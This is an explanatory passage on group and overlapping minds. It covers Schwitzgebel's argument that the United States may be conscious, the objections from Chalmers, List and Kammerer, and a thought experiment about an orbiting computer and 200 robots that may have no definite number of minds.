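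Schwitzgebel directs his own argument at materialists, who think people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. He imagines two alien species. "Supersquids" have brains spread across a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light and can swim off separately without interrupting the animal's thoughts. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but have ten million insects inside them instead of neurons. Both species talk about their experiences as we do. Schwitzgebel thinks materialists should accept that they are conscious, because refusing would be a prejudice in favour of bodies like ours.

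Materialists usually think rabbits are conscious too, so a conscious being doesn't have to be very clever. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States has the features materialists tend to look for in a conscious being. It responds to threats, monitors its own condition through agencies such as the Census Bureau, and negotiates with other countries.

It also contains a great deal of communication. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If 1 in 300 of those cells is responding to something another person has done, that gives

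3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴

This is a very generous way to count, since a person looking at a parked car doesn't receive a separate message through each cell. Schwitzgebel agrees that the quantity of information isn't enough and that the information must also guide coordinated action.

David Chalmers suggested what seems to me the most serious objection, though he didn't endorse it.

He proposed that the country's abilities might come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the way they interact. If a mammoth had just two tiny people inside, who talked to each other and worked its legs, few of us would think the mammoth was a third conscious being.

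Schwitzgebel replies that conscious animals also rely on capable parts. A rabbit may spot a snake mainly through processing in its visual system, which then alerts the rest of the animal. He adds that 300 million people exchange far more information than two. This is a fair reply, but a diplomat understands the statement she reads out, unlike a rabbit's visual system, which doesn't understand what a snake is. A country's statements are therefore weaker evidence of a national mind than they would be if no citizen understood them. A bee swarm's choice is stronger evidence of a group mind by this standard, because it depends so much on how the scouts interact, but a swarm does far less than a rabbit.

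Other philosophers have looked for a principle that rules out conscious groups. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) uses integrated information theory to argue tentatively that companies and states lack consciousness. A person's brain is presumably much more integrated than a country, so the theory would count the person as conscious and not the country. Schwitzgebel objects that, under the theory, one more ballot in a large and complicated enough election could reverse this, making every voter unconscious without changing anything they said or did.

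Kammerer (2015) defends a narrower rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, which excludes groups whose conscious members are related to the whole in a particular way. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the rule looks ad hoc and may not exclude every real group. He doesn't insist that the United States is conscious, and allows that his argument may instead be a reason to distrust grand theories of the mind.

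### Minds that overlap or can't be counted

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, imagine a computer in orbit that communicates with 200 humanoid robots on the planet below. There is presumably one mind if the robots only send the computer pictures and sound, and 200 if the robots do all the thinking and the computer only passes on messages.

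The difficult cases are in between. Suppose a robot plans to pick one flower while the computer plans for it to pick another. Each plan has a strength, say 3.4 for the robot's and 2.6 for the computer's, and the robot carries out the stronger plan regardless of its source. If enough of the system works like this, it becomes hard to say whether the robot and the computer are two minds or parts of one. It may also be unclear whether the computer is examining its own mind or consulting another when it checks what a robot has seen.

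Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that such a system might have no definite number of minds, as Nagel thought was true of split-brain patients. If you could gradually merge two minds by adding one small link at a time, it would be surprising if any single link turned two minds into one. They mention split-brain patients and octopuses as possible real examples.

The main objection is that experience doesn't seem to come in degrees in this way. Either there is something it is like to be a particular robot or there isn't, so the number of subjects must be a whole number, even if the connections between them vary smoothly.

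Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer with a case of overlap. Two robots do most of their thinking in a shared box. One has experiences *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the other has *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, where *b*, *c* and *d* depend on the box. Someone then switches off *a* and *e*, which leaves the robots with the same experiences. If they become one mind, a tiny change has merged two subjects. On that view, if 200 robots shared 999,999 experiences and had one private experience each, someone could switch between 200 minds and one by turning the private experiences on and off, while hardly changing what anybody felt. If the two robots remain separate, there are two minds whose experiences don't differ at all.

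Both results are strange, but neither is contradictory, and someone who thinks minds always come in whole numbers could accept one of them. The alternative is also strange. If a robot in the system felt pain, there might be no definite number of subjects in pain, which is harder to understand than there being no definite number of clouds in the sky. The argument is most persuasive to people who already think that connections determine how many minds there are.

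### What the human models need

The comparison with automatic movement needs a centre that sets goals and something else that carries them out. The split-brain comparison needs a system that has been divided, and it works best if that system was known to be conscious before the division.

| Case | A centre that sets goals | A former whole that was divided |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | Yes, its brain | No |
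| Sea urchin | None known | No |
| Honeybee swarm | No, the scouts decide together | Yes, the parent colony |
| United States | Partly, its government | Yes, the British Empire |
| Computer and robots | Depends on the design | Depends on how someone built it |

A country delegates, because its government sets goals and leaves the details to other people. But those people have minds of their own, whereas the comparison with walking or breathing was meant to show that an octopus's arms probably don't.

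The swarm and the United States both began when a larger group divided, but neither is much like a split-brain patient. The patient was certainly conscious before the operation, but nobody knows whether a bee colony or an empire ever was. The imagined robots could be more like the patient if engineers started with a system that clearly had one mind and then cut its connections one by one.
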